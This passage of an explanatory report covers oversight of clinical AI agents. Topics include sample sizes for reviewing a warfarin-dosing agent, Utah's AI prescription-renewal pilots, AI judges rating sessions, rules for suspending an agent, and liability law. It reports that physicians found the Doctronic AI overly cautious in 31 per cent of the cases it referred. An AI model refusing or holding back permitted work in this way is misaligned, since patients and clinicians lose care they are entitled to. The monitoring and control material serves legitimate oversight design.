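Suppose a share *p* of all sessions is harmful and the clinic picks *n* sessions at random. The chance that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one harmful session is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance when 1 per cent of sessions are harmful, *n* has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, which means 299 sessions. Rarer harm takes far more:

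| Share of sessions that are harmful | Random sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If reviewers find no harm in *n* sessions, the same formula gives the highest plausible rate of harm (the upper 95 per cent limit) as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 250 sessions, the limit is about 1.2 per cent. The warfarin clinic runs about 2,400 sessions in a month of 20 working days, so nearly 29 sessions that month could plausibly be harmful even if reviewers found no harm in a sample of 250.

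If reviewers find no problems in a sample of 250 sessions, the upper limit on the problem rate is almost the same whether the clinic runs 2,400 sessions or 240,000. A promise to review "5 per cent of sessions" therefore means little without the number of sessions that represents.

These calculations hold only for a random sample. Software should draw it from all the sessions in the period, including those in which the pharmacist rejected the proposal. If reviewers choose sessions themselves, they tend to pick the ones they remember.

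### Oversampling risky sessions

A purely random sample consists mostly of routine sessions, from which reviewers learn little. The clinic can review more of the risky sessions, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it calculates the rate.

Suppose 400 of the month's 2,400 sessions began with an unexplained INR. The clinic reviews 150 of those and 100 of the other 2,000.

| Group | Sessions | Reviewed | Found harmful | Each reviewed session stands for | Estimated harmful sessions |
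|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained INR | 400 | 150 | 12 | 2.67 | 32 |
| All others | 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 2,400 | 250 | 13 | | 52 |

An estimated 52 of the 2,400 sessions were harmful, or 2.2 per cent. The unweighted rate, 13 of the 250 reviewed sessions or 5.2 per cent, is far too high because the sample contains so many risky sessions. The weights in the fifth column correct this by counting each reviewed session as the number of sessions it represents. Chen and colleagues weighted their physicians' ratings in the same way.

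A simple random sample of 250 would probably have included five or six harmful sessions. Oversampling gave the clinic 13 to learn from, but it did not make the estimate of the overall rate much more precise. One harmful session in the routine group accounts for 20 of the estimated 52 harmful sessions. If reviewers had found no harmful routine sessions, the estimated rate would have been 1.3 per cent, and if they had found two, it would have been 3.0 per cent. A clinic that mainly wants an accurate rate should move some of its reviews back to the routine group.

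### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has a written plan for moving from review of every case to review of a sample. The plan covers an AI system, run by the company Doctronic, that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, a licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

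The state later changed the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

The drug list covers about 190 medicines, from hay fever tablets to the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. Suppose only ten of the first 250 prescriptions had been for anticoagulants. Finding no harm in those ten cases would put an upper limit of 26 per cent on the rate of harm for that group. Finding none in 250 anticoagulant cases would lower the limit to 1.2 per cent.

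Reviewing renewals by drug group can still miss problems with a rarely used drug. The agreement's list put flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones, in the same class as common blood pressure tablets. If the groups follow those classes, 250 cardiovascular renewals might have included only two or three for flecainide. The state has since removed flecainide from the list.

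The signed agreement counts patients, while the new rule counts prescriptions. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI has recorded a patient's history wrongly, all of that patient's renewals may share the mistake, so reviewers can learn less from 250 prescriptions than from 250 patients.

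Two other Utah pilots have similar stages. The company Legion renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The limits in this table treat each patient or request as an independent case.

| Pilot | Reviewed before issue | Upper limit if none is harmful | Then reviewed afterwards | Upper limit if none is harmful | Later |
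|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per group | 1.2% | 1,000 patients | 0.3% | 5–10% a month |
| Legion | 250 requests | 1.2% | 1,000 requests | 0.3% | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | 100 patients | 3.0% | 500 patients | 0.6% | Sample each week |

The last stage is the weakest for a small pilot. If 1 per cent of Doctronic's renewals were harmful, a 5 per cent sample of 2,000 monthly renewals would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one harmful case, and a 10 per cent sample would have an 88 per cent chance. At 200 renewals a month, a 5 per cent sample would be ten cases, and the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Setting a minimum number of reviews would be safer than setting a percentage.

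### What Utah's results show

The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They judged the AI overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed on.

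Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. If it contained 100 recommended renewals, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 91 per cent would run from 84 to 95 per cent. With 250, it would run from 87 to 94 per cent.

A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and mostly agreed with the AI. The state could therefore report that at least one physician had found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. But rechecking disagreements alone can only raise that figure. Finding errors that the first physician missed also requires rechecking a sample of the renewals on which the physician and the AI agreed.

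The state's reports on risk have the same gap. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. It also reports that Doctronic rated the disagreements for medical risk, and that the highest rating was "minor-to-moderate". That is mildly reassuring, but if the AI renews a drug that a patient should have stopped and the physician approves it, the case never enters the analysis. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This makes the 91 per cent look better, but doesn't show how often the AI and the reviewer are both wrong about the same case.

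Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the sessions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the health policy professor Michelle Mello noted early in the pilot that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

Doctronic's agreement requires benchmarks for how often physicians and the AI agree, but sets no number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set stricter terms for Legion, which must reach more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall well short of both thresholds, and 97 per cent would also miss them, though the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

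Legion's threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250. A system with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would pass by chance 13 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 99 per cent would fail 11 per cent of the time. The test is useful but far from exact, which is a good reason to follow it with a larger one.

All these results describe the system as it was when the physicians reviewed it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how often it had been overcautious. A version tuned this way will approve renewals that the old one passed to physicians, and the earlier reviews contain little evidence about those approvals. After such a change, the count should start again, at least for those renewals.

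The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still doing so in July, but that Doctronic expected to move to automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare describes the next stage as a check of 10 per cent of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to check every renewal for 1,000 patients. If each of those patients had one renewal, a 10 per cent check would cover about 100 renewals, and finding no errors would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

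### Having one model rate another's sessions

Doctronic's agreement also provides for a language model to review every patient interaction. A model can read all of a month's 2,400 warfarin sessions, while two pharmacists struggle to read 250 of them.

Such a model, often called an AI judge, receives a session and written instructions for rating it. In ClinTraj, Chen and colleagues gave their judge the general scoring rules, the physicians' guide to the patient's disease, the decision, and the evidence available when the system made that decision. The judge also received the patient's final diagnosis, but not the identity of the AI system.

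The judge was much harsher than the physicians. It called 50.0 per cent of decisions potentially unsafe, while the physicians called 23.5 per cent unsafe. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each rater gave as many "unsafe" ratings as before but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At these rates, the raters would agree on 50 per cent of decisions by chance, so a kappa of 0.21 corresponds to agreement on about 60 per cent.

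If all three figures refer to the same yes-or-no ratings, they imply roughly this pattern for every 1,000 decisions:

| | Physicians: unsafe | Physicians: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 170 | 330 | 500 |
| Judge: not unsafe | 65 | 435 | 500 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

If a hospital reported the judge's rate as its rate of harm, the result would be more than twice the physicians' figure. The hospital would also miss 65 of the 235 decisions that physicians considered unsafe if it treated unflagged decisions as safe.

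The physicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because the ten raters in the study's pilot agreed on harm only slightly more than chance would predict. Part of the low kappa may come from the difficulty of the question. But random disagreement among physicians would not by itself make the judge flag twice as many decisions, so the judge was also applying a stricter standard.

Screening is still useful for choosing which sessions people read. In the table, someone who read only the flagged half would find 72 per cent of the decisions that physicians considered unsafe, compared with 50 per cent from reading a random half. The warfarin clinic can review more of the flagged sessions and weight the results to estimate the overall rate. The judge's mistakes then don't bias the estimate, as long as pharmacists also review a random sample of the unflagged sessions.

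AI judges are probably better at narrow factual checks than at rating harm. For example, a judge could check whether the message to the patient gives the same dose as the order. For the session with the INR of 3.6, a judge would have been more likely to flag the problem if it had been asked whether anyone had recorded a question about new medicines than if it had been asked whether the plan was safe.

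The clinic can also track the share of sessions that the judge flags. If it rises from 20 per cent one month to 35 per cent the next, something has probably changed. The clinic should keep the judge's model and instructions the same across the months it compares, because changing either could also change the share.

### Who acts on a finding

A review protects patients only if someone acts on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Somebody has to decide whether to intervene, and nobody is responsible for that decision when the findings go into a monthly report sent to a shared mailbox. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, so the number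 of sessions reviewed does not measure its success.

They distinguish at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs before they cause harm, systemic oversight changes the AI system or the way people work with it, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. The warfarin clinic could assign its findings in this way:

| Finding | Who receives it | Intervention | Layer |
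|---|---|---|---|
| A patient in a reviewed session may still come to harm | Pharmacist on duty, at once | Phone the patient and correct the order | Real-time |
| Several sessions have the same fault | Clinic lead and vendor, within a day | Correct the screen or rule, and search the log for other patients affected | Systemic |
| The number of harmful sessions reaches a set limit | Lead pharmacist, who can act immediately, then the governance committee | Require approval again, or suspend the agent | Systemic |
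| The vendor changed the model without telling the hospital | Compliance officer | Enforce the contract | Compliance |

The clinic should review some high-risk sessions every day. A monthly sample can help estimate a rate, but by the time someone reads a three-week-old session, it is usually too late to help that patient.

### When to narrow or suspend the agent

The clinic should set its limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who like the agent will explain away a bad month.

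Suppose the clinic lets the agent continue unchanged doses at A3 and accepts harm in 1 per cent of those sessions. Each month, pharmacists review 250 of the sessions, chosen at random. If the true rate is 1 per cent, they should find two or three harmful sessions on average. If the clinic withdrew the permission whenever they found three or more, it would do so in 46 per cent of months, even though the rate was still acceptable. If it withdrew the permission only when they found six or more, it would do so in about 4 per cent of months, or once every two years. If the true rate rose to 3 per cent, pharmacists would find six or more in 76 per cent of months.

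A sensible rule might be to review a second sample of 250 in the same month if the first contains four or five harmful sessions, and to return the action to A2, so that a pharmacist again approves each dose, if it contains six or more. The clinic should also suspend the action after a single session at level 3 until someone has explained what happened, because another patient could have a bleed or a stroke while the clinic waits for statistical proof.

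Utah's rules are clearer about when a pilot can advance than about when it should return to an earlier stage. The *Frequently Asked Questions* page states that a pilot that misses a benchmark cannot advance, and that the office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason. But Doctronic's agreement doesn't set an error rate at which physicians would go back to reviewing every renewal. The office can still order them to do so, but it would have to decide what level of harm is too high in the middle of a dispute.

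### Investigating one incident without hindsight bias

Suppose the patient with the INR of 3.6 has a serious bleed five days later. Anyone who then reads the session knows about the bleed, so the missing antibiotic seems obvious. This is hindsight bias, which tends to lead investigators to blame the last person who could have prevented the harm.

Chen and colleagues wrote four rules against it for their AI judge:

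- Judge each decision on the evidence available at the time.
- Accept any alternative that is clinically defensible.
- Don't penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supports it.
- Rate potential harm as moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient.

The judge and the human raters were also not shown later evidence or the clinicians' later actions, but they did know the final diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis helps reveal missed risks but may also make those risks look more obvious than they were.

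For a single incident, a hospital can also hide the outcome from some of its reviewers. It could show five pharmacists from another clinic the screen and chart as they stood at 09:41, when the pharmacist accepted the dose, mixed in with four similar sessions that ended well. The five would say what they would do in each case, in about the time a pharmacist normally has. If four of them accept the dose, retraining A. Reyes is unlikely to prevent the next bleed, and the clinic should start with the screen. If four stop to phone the patient, the investigators should ask what was different that morning, such as the length of the queue. Five answers can't settle the matter, but they are better evidence than the opinion of a committee that knows about the bleed.

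The investigators should wait until then to use what they know about the outcome. They can work back from the antibiotic to find every point where someone could have learned about it, including the agent's first search, the message to the patient and the urgent-care clinic's discharge letter. They should interview Reyes early, before knowledge of the outcome changes what Reyes remembers, and ask what Reyes believed the medication list covered.

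The clinic shouldn't wait for the investigation to end before it searches the log for similar sessions without a bleed and phones those patients.

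## Legal duties and responsibility for errors

If the patient with the INR of 3.6 has a serious bleed, a regulator or a court may ask whether someone failed in a legal duty. Some duties concern records, such as keeping a log for a set time, and others concern the power to intervene, such as giving a named person the means to stop the agent. A hospital can meet all its record-keeping duties and still have nobody who could have stopped the order.

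### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its most demanding duties on high-risk systems, and a warfarin dosing agent would probably count as one. The Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent body's assessment before sale, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation usually requires this assessment for software that informs treatment decisions. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

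| Article | Who has the duty | Requirement | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (here, the vendor) | The system can automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | Records |
| 14 | Provider | Overseers can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it | Intervention |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Records |
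| 26 | Deployer (here, the hospital) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk; keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Both |

Article 12 leaves most of the log's content open. A line reading "safety checks passed" would be hard to defend, because nobody could use it to identify a risk. But the article does not specify whether the log must include the text on the pharmacist's screen, so a hospital that wants this text should require it in the contract.

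Article 14's provision on automation bias is weak protection by itself. It requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when researchers planted errors in the advice. The powers to override and stop the system are more useful, provided the overseer has time to use them. Article 26 doesn't mention time. A regulator could interpret its phrase "necessary support" to include adequate staffing, but a hospital might argue that one well-trained pharmacist with full authority, reviewing 120 proposals a day, is enough.

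Article 26 also requires the hospital to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty might apply to a medication list that omits other clinics' prescriptions, though the hospital could argue that it does not control those clinics' records.

These duties don't apply to the warfarin agent yet. In July, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

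Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that systems already on the market before the Annex III date need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Act has a similar exception for older systems in regulated products, so a dosing agent sold in 2027 could remain outside these articles for years. Vendors update agents often, and hospitals may well disagree with them about which updates count as substantial.

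The link to medical device law may also change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed new device rules that would amend the AI Act. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), the proposal would move medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The four articles in the table do not apply directly to Section B products, so the EU would have to add any equivalent duties through device law. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, and it allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law already has equivalent rules on AI.

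### What US law requires

The United States has no single law on clinical AI agents. A hospital's duties come from separate laws on privacy, medical devices, record software and insurance.

The security rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data, review audit logs regularly, and give each user a unique identifier. The last requirement may be hard to reconcile with an agent that works under a pharmacist's login. These record-keeping duties are meant to protect patient data, so a hospital could meet them with an EHR audit log that contains nothing about why the agent chose a dose. The Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter security rule in January 2025, so a hospital should check the current text before it sets its logging policy.

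The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's record or a guideline, and it must provide recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "apply their own judgment when making final decisions".

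The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that advises on time-critical decisions still does not qualify, because the clinician may not have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that recommends a mealtime insulin dose would probably be excluded for this reason.

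The test concerns what a clinician could review, so nobody has to show that a clinician did review it. It also doesn't require a session log or a stop control. Software that gives a pharmacist access to every past INR, the dosing rule and the limits of the medication list might pass the test even if the pharmacist has 30 seconds per proposal and never opens any of these. The FDA would then leave the checking to a clinician who has no time to do it. However, the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals, so it probably would not apply to an agent that messages patients or changes doses itself.

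The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) notes that no national policy guides the development and adoption of AI that is not a medical device. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

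A 2024 federal rule required makers of certified record systems to disclose facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as training data, intended use and test results. In December 2025, the government proposed dropping this requirement. The disclosures describe the tool in general, so they don't give a hospital a record of a session or a way to stop one. A hospital can avoid depending on the rule by requiring the same disclosures in its contract. Another 2024 rule requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by their decision support tools. To do this well, they need session records they can compare across groups of patients.

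Several states require a human decision, mostly when an insurer refuses to pay for care. Under Texas's SB 815, an appropriately qualified human reviewer must make any decision that care is not medically necessary, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The law also lets the state audit insurers' use of AI in these reviews. California has required a licensed professional to make the same kind of decision since January 2025. These laws let a person reject the software's answer, but requiring a human decision does little without a standard for the review. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed denials after an average of 1.2 seconds. Utah's draft addresses this problem more directly by ruling out reviews by people without enough time or information.

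### Who answers for an error

If the patient sues for negligence in the United States, they usually have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the expected standard, and so caused the injury. In this case, the patient could make a reasonable argument against the pharmacist, the hospital and the vendor.

The argument against the pharmacist, A. Reyes, is that a careful pharmacist asks about new medicines after an unexplained INR result, whether or not an AI system has proposed a dose. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and the patient could also claim that this hospital was itself negligent in deploying an agent that searched only one hospital's prescriptions and in giving one pharmacist 120 proposals a day. If the vendor wrote the screen text, it told Reyes that there were "no interacting drugs" when the agent had not checked other clinics' prescriptions.

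The claim against the vendor may be the hardest to win, partly because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor could try to use an approval step to avoid liability in the same way, even if the approver had no realistic chance of finding the error.

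That is one case in one state, and courts may be moving in the other direction. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. He also points to unsolved problems, such as how to prove fault inside an opaque model and how to divide responsibility when several companies build a system.

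Contracts can determine who ultimately pays for an error. An indemnification clause, for example, obliges one party to cover the other's losses. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises health care organisations to use the buyer's market to bargain for indemnification by the developer, adequate insurance, information that helps them monitor the tool, and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use do not apply. A hospital that signs the vendor's standard contract may instead have to indemnify the vendor.

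The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make claims against vendors easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software and AI. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the vendor was negligent. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the vendor fails to comply. A vendor that cannot produce its session logs could therefore be worse off than one whose logs show a mistake. The directive doesn't cover negligent care by a hospital or pharmacist, which national law still governs.

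### How a session log can help or hurt the clinician

The usable log of the dose change contains evidence for both sides.

| Evidence | Argument against Reyes | Argument for Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes accepted the proposal 22 seconds after opening it | This was too short for a careful review | A longer look at the same data would not have revealed the antibiotic |
| Reyes did not open the medication list | Reyes skipped an easy check | The antibiotic was not on the list, and the screen kept the list closed by default |
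| The screen text was "INR 3.6, no interacting drugs" | The unexplained INR should still have prompted a question | The text was misleading, and Reyes did not write it |
| The agent made 120 proposals that day | Reyes continued to approve them instead of asking for help | The hospital set the workload |

Without the stored screen text, Reyes would have only their own memory to support the third argument. A log containing only a name, an order and the word "Approved" would leave the argument against Reyes largely intact and remove most of the defence.

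The 22 seconds may matter more to a jury than to causation, because rereading the chart for longer would not have changed the dose. But the patient's lawyer can point out that someone who approves a proposal in 22 seconds has not phoned the patient. Mock jurors were also harsher on a radiologist who read a scan only once, which suggests that people judge how a clinician worked as well as the result.

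A pattern of quick approvals is worse for the hospital than a single quick approval. If the log shows that pharmacists accepted most proposals within ten seconds for six months, the hospital can't easily claim that it relied on careful review, because it had those figures the whole time.

Some hospitals might avoid testing how well their reviewers catch errors because a patient's lawyer could ask for the results. If reviewers miss half of the seeded mistakes that require a phone call, and the hospital changes nothing, those results could be damaging. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 can keep analyses confidential if a hospital prepares them for a patient safety organisation. It does not protect original records such as the chart or the session log. The hospital should decide with its lawyers how to handle test results before it begins testing. Not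 testing is a poor solution, because the log still records quick approvals and patients remain exposed to errors that the hospital could have found.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for most disputes. Many US states give patients two years or more to sue, and the EU's new directive allows three years from when the patient knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the hospital deletes its logs after six months, Reyes may lose the evidence about the screen text before anyone files a claim. Hospitals should base how long they keep logs on the time limits for claims, and stop routine deletion for any session that might lead to a claim.

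### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

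Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as one of its cases. A control-room light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators received much of the blame. The statement "no interacting drugs" is misleading in the same way, because it gives the impression that there are none when a check has only failed to find any.

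Reyes had little control over the agent, the screen or the queue, but Reyes's name is on the order. A hospital could discipline Reyes, report that it had dealt with the human error and leave the screen unchanged.

Clinicians can face risks whether they follow an AI tool or override it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If they override it, they have to document their reasons and reassure the patient, and they risk liability for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI, which would make ignoring good advice riskier.

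An operator with limited control can still be at fault. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. However, Uber had also decided to rely on one person to watch a car that mostly drove itself. In the warfarin case, an investigation can conclude both that Reyes should have phoned the patient and that the hospital had made such calls unlikely. Elish's idea is most useful for asking what each party could have changed. It does not show how often clinicians take the blame for AI errors, and there are too few court decisions on clinical AI to tell.

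### How much to rely on individual clinicians

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants physicians to keep their central role without carrying all the risk. In its liability framework of 29 October, the AMA assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). It does not want physicians to serve as the safeguard against harm from tools that other people largely build and deploy (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

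In November, the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Developers would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that resulted.

There is a good argument for this division. A physician can examine the patient, notice what the chart leaves out and answer to a licensing board, but may have no way to discover that an agent used incomplete laboratory results. Making the vendor liable for that kind of error puts the cost on the company that can fix it. The AMA has an interest in this plan because it represents physicians, who would keep their authority and reduce their liability, but the argument can still be sound.

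Much would depend on what "as intended" means. If the vendor's instructions require a pharmacist to confirm every medicine with every patient, Reyes did not use the agent as intended and would lose an equivalent protection. Vendors would then have a reason to write instructions that nobody could follow in four minutes. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the protection on what a reasonable clinician could do under the hospital's working conditions.

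AMIA also wants people to make the final clinical choices, but puts more weight on what regulators and institutions do beforehand. It proposes clear information about training data and model design, standard labelling like that used for drugs, clinical validation, and monitoring after deployment. Systems that act without a clinician would face the closest regulation. The comparison with drugs is persuasive because doctors can prescribe an antibiotic safely without having run the trial, and they aren't expected to detect manufacturing faults by looking at the tablets.

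AMIA wants consistent federal law because state rules may conflict and lead to different decisions in comparable cases. Consistent law would benefit a hospital group with clinics in several states. But a national rule could be weak, and states such as Utah can try stricter definitions of review sooner. AMIA asks policymakers to clarify liability rules after more testing and analysis, so it gives Reyes less of an answer than the AMA does.

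W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would rely much less on individual clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, he argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI, and that better training won't remove automation bias or heavy workloads. Price cites a system that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at others. It failed because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings, a problem that a doctor reading one X-ray would be unlikely to discover.

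For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, Price would have the FDA require developers to test systems with minimal clinician oversight, and have experts audit random samples once the systems are in use. This would be most valuable in places with few doctors, because a system that is safe only when a specialist checks it is of little use to a clinic without one.

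The main weakness of Price's plan is auditing, because random samples can miss rare but deadly errors and usually catch other errors too late to help the patient. The plan therefore requires strong testing before deployment and automatic checks during use.

The harshest criticism comes from Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue in a June viewpoint in *The Lancet* that human review of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection (summarised in the same journal by Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They say clinicians lack the time and conditions to question the software. They also argue that AI can amplify existing inequalities, and that a lone reviewer, whom the oversight model treats as neutral, may miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

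The second reason is a stronger objection than lack of time, because giving Reyes more time would not resolve it. Suppose the agent's doses are worse for elderly patients who speak little English and get prescriptions from several clinics. Reyes might see three of these patients in a week, each with a plausible dose. The pattern would appear only if someone thought to compare patient groups across thousands of sessions.

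Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one voice in clinical deliberation, moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and letting communities govern the tools and suspend harmful ones. Patients might notice problems that a hospital committee would miss or tolerate. But someone would have to decide who represents the community and how quickly it could act if an agent started giving dangerous doses. Calling all review "symbolic" is also too strong, because physicians in the patient-message simulation still caught about a third of the planted errors, which is some protection, though poor.

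A clinician's sign-off is not enough under any of the four positions. They differ most over what should happen when an agent does well without a reviewer. For example, a rural clinic might have no pharmacist but be able to use an agent that makes fewer harmful dosing errors than pharmacists in independent tests. Price's approach could allow the agent to set doses there, subject to audits. The AMA would still want a physician in charge, and Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA insists doctors remain central to care. AMIA's policies would keep an accountable person involved and subject the agent to the strictest regulation. Abulibdeh and colleagues' proposals would raise the questions of whether the tests included people like the clinic's patients and whether those patients could have the agent switched off.

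Better evidence could settle part of this disagreement. If studies repeatedly found that reviewers introduced more dosing errors than they corrected, the safety argument for approving every dose would fail, though a clinic might still require human approval in the most dangerous cases. But no trial can establish whether patients are entitled to have a licensed person decide their treatment even if that person makes more mistakes than the agent.
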